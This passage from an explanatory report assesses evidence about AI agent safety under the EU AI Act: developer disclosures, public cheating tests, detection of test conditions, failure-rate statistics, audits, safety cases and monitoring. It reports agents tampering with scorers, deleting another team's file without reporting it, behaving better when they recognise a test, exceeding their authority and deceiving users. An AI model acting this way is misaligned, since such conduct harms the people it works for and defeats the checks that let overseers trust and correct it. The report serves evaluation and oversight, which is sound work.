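Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that the EU's concept of trust was too simple. They are unsure whether the Act can create trust among citizens, and warn that people may trust AI more or less than it deserves. For agents, too much trust is probably the greater danger, since a user who sees a CE mark may stop checking what the agent does.

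One reply is that this criticism expects too much of legislation. A law can set minimum standards and assign duties, but it cannot guarantee good conduct. The kettle that arrived broken in the refund example would also have carried a CE mark. The mark identifies a manufacturer that has declared the product safe and must answer for that declaration, but it does not guarantee the kettle's quality.

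The reply is right about what legislation can do, though on this view a CE mark is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Its best point is that some of the Act's duties produce better evidence. Without logs, monitoring and incident reports, nobody could judge a hiring agent's conduct. But most of this evidence goes to the builder, the employer or an authority, and the public will see little of it.

### What developers disclose about safety

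Companies could publish more than the law requires, but few do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
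|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documented testing by third parties | 3 |
| System card (a developer's account of tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| No documented compliance standards | 5 |
| Published results on capability tests | 9 |

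Of the 30 agents, only five lacked a documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published safety results. At least 20 therefore had a documented standard but no published safety results. These standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, mostly concern how a company protects information. They are useful to a buyer worried about data leaks, but they do not measure how often an agent takes a wrong or harmful action.

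Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to build their own agents. HubSpot lists compliance certifications and had the security firm PacketLabs try to break into Breeze. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so customers know that the test took place but not what it found.

Staufer and colleagues found the largest gaps in agents for businesses, where 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. The four system cards covered Claude Code, two OpenAI products and one Google product. Companies that build agents on other firms' models often leave safety reporting to the model's developer.

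The Index measures what developers disclose, so an empty entry does not mean that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index also excludes agents made for a single field, such as hiring. Some developers have probably published more since the end of 2025.

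The high-risk rules will help the employer that buys a hiring agent, because the builder must state the agent's accuracy in the instructions. They will help candidates less, since the full technical documentation goes only to authorities.

### A public test of how often agents cheat

Outsiders can also test agents. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without achieving the task's purpose.

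*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or by crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

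In Gray Swan's tests of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The AI Act sets no maximum cheating rate, so a refund agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra and one built on Gemini 3.8 Flash could both meet the same legal duties.

#### Limits of the test

Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, roughly the precision that 140 independent runs would give. A buyer has good reason to prefer a model at 0.8% to one at 62.8%, but little reason to prefer a model at 4% to one at 7% on this test alone.

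Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This makes the scores more meaningful, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair or realistic. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The ranking also applies only to cheating. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the strongest. And the scenarios use Gray Swan's own tasks and tools, so the shop's agent might cheat more or less often than its model did in the test, depending on the targets and permissions the shop gives it.

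#### Who decides what counts as cheating

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges to detect cheating by agents, and that both can be unreliable. He instead plants known loopholes in coding tasks, so that software can record when an agent uses one. The method should be dependable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

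Testers who use AI judges present their figures cautiously. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. The institute improved the monitor several times and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. When NIST searched older test records for cheating, it warned that its figures show only what its tool detected and don't measure any model's behavior in absolute terms.

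### What happens when an agent recognises a test

All such results are informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A model may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a password left in an obvious place. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test shows only how it behaves under observation. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

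Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will measure a cheating rate of about 0.5%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from copies of real work. They can also search the agent's reasoning text for remarks about being tested, although finding none proves little. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic had told some of the models that broke into real companies that they were in a simulation.

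### How many clean runs a low failure rate requires

Even with a perfectly realistic test, showing that serious failures are rare takes a great many runs. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

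Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The table applies this to a shop whose agent handles 200 complaints a day, or 73,000 a year.

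| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 730 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 73 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 7 |

The failure rate a company needs to demonstrate depends on how bad the failure is. Seven wrong refunds a year would hardly matter to the shop, but seven deleted customer databases would ruin it. If one run in the series fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

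The main obstacle may be the time it takes to check the results, rather than computing power. If a person needs five minutes to judge whether the hiring agent ranked a set of candidates properly, checking 30,000 runs takes 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A builder could use an AI judge instead, but any failures it missed would count as clean runs.

#### Why repeating the same tests is not enough

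The calculation assumes the runs are independent. A tester could reach 30,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 1,200 times each. But if the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, the runs are closer to 25 independent tests than to 30,000, and the upper bound is about 11%.

The result also applies only to conditions like those tested. Correct handling of 30,000 English complaints is weak evidence of how an agent will handle complaints in Finnish, and weaker evidence of what it will do with a new payment tool. The result can become out of date gradually as the agent's behaviour drifts, or immediately if its model is replaced.

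Attackers search for the inputs that make an agent fail, so an agent's failure rate on ordinary customers' complaints puts no limit on its failure rate against attackers. Gray Swan (2025) reported that in a public competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models succeeded, or roughly 3.4%.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test their systems against them. It sets no numbers and says only that the thresholds must suit the system's purpose. A provider that chose a 1% failure rate as its threshold could meet it with 300 clean runs, but whether that threshold was appropriate would be open to argument.

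Some claims need no such statistics. If the payment service rejects every refund above €100, engineers can verify that limit by examining the service, however the model behaves. It is much easier to show that an agent cannot do something than that it will not, which is a strong reason to follow the security agencies in assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly.

### Ways to close the gap

A hard limit can cap the size of a refund, but it cannot ensure that a ranking is fair. For conduct that software cannot simply block, companies and authorities have several other sources of evidence, though each misses some problems.

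| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Whether a company's evidence supports its claims | What the company withholds, or changes later |
| Safety case | Which assumptions a claim of safety depends on | That the assumptions are true |
| Staged release | How the agent behaves with real users while its access is limited | Very rare failures, or behaviour after its access widens |
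| Monitoring in use | Failures in actual conditions, soon after they happen | Failures that the monitor misses |
| Incident records | That a kind of failure happens, and how | How often it happens |

#### Outside audits

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Its reviews show what an auditor can find and how much that depends on access.

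In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. An auditor can reject an argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

The August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for agents because they do a growing share of that work, and faster progress leaves less time to test each new model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure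 could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The risk report's public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it understated how close the company might be to the threshold, which only readers with access to the private version could have noticed.

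Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers go faster, is fair, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's judgement partly on trust. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

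Some audits give the auditor much less to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A buyer told that an agent has passed an outside audit should therefore ask what the auditors saw and who could stop them from publishing.

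Audits also go out of date. METR (2026) reviewed an assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinion. Few auditors of ordinary business agents are likely to have such an arrangement.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Anthropic organises part of its August report in much this way, around eight main claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected tendencies to act against the company's intentions. The company supports this claim with four narrower ones, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the models in question, and tests of their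 behaviour.

Laying out the argument helps critics find its weak points. For example, if the models recognised the tests, the evidence from testing is much weaker. The evidence from earlier models could be weaker too, because those models might also have recognised their tests. Four reasons that share a flaw support the conclusion much less than four independent reasons would.

The builder of a hiring agent could write a simpler case, claiming that the agent does not disadvantage women and supporting this with test CVs, a monthly comparison of shortlists and a recruiter's power to change the ranking. An employer could ask whether recruiters ever change it. A conformity assessment might contain the same facts, but a reader would have to work out how they support the claim.

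#### Staged release

The shop could let its agent handle one complaint in ten at first, have an employee check every refund, and expand its use if the results are good. Because the complaints come from real customers, the shop need not worry much about whether the agent recognises a test.

But at 20 complaints a day, the shop would need five months to collect the 3,000 clean cases that put the failure rate below 0.1%. The builder might well have replaced the model by then. The trial would also provide little evidence about what happens once the employee stops checking. And the early customers suffer the consequences of any mistakes, which is tolerable for refunds but harder to justify for job applications.

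#### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can continue after a trial ends and can catch failures that no tester thought of. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if anyone had applied it.

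This finding is encouraging, but METR could record only incidents that somebody had found, so its list would omit any that an agent had successfully hidden. The finding therefore supports routine monitoring as a defence against known kinds of misconduct, but cannot show that monitoring catches everything.

A company can plant known failures to estimate how many real ones its monitor misses. If the monitor detects 80 of 100 planted failures and finds eight real ones in 10,000 tasks, the true number is probably nearer ten. This estimate will be too low if real failures are harder to spot than planted ones. The AI Security Institute has evidence that models are getting harder to monitor, so companies will have to repeat the test.

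#### Incident records

Public records gather experience that no single company has. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a site by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 618 of them as significant and 121 as severe. The site presents the reports as users' accounts, not verified events. Some users may have blamed an agent for their own mistakes, and many others will never have reported a failure.

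Builders can use such a record to find risks they had overlooked. For example, 237 of the reports involve unauthorised access and 45 involve tampering with tests. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from 121 severe reports without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. A popular agent may also collect more reports than a worse one that few people use.

Developers and large deployers often know how many tasks their agents complete. If they published that number with the number of incidents, outsiders could at least compare the reported rates and ask why some were unusually low. The AI Act's reporting duties do not require providers to publish either figure.
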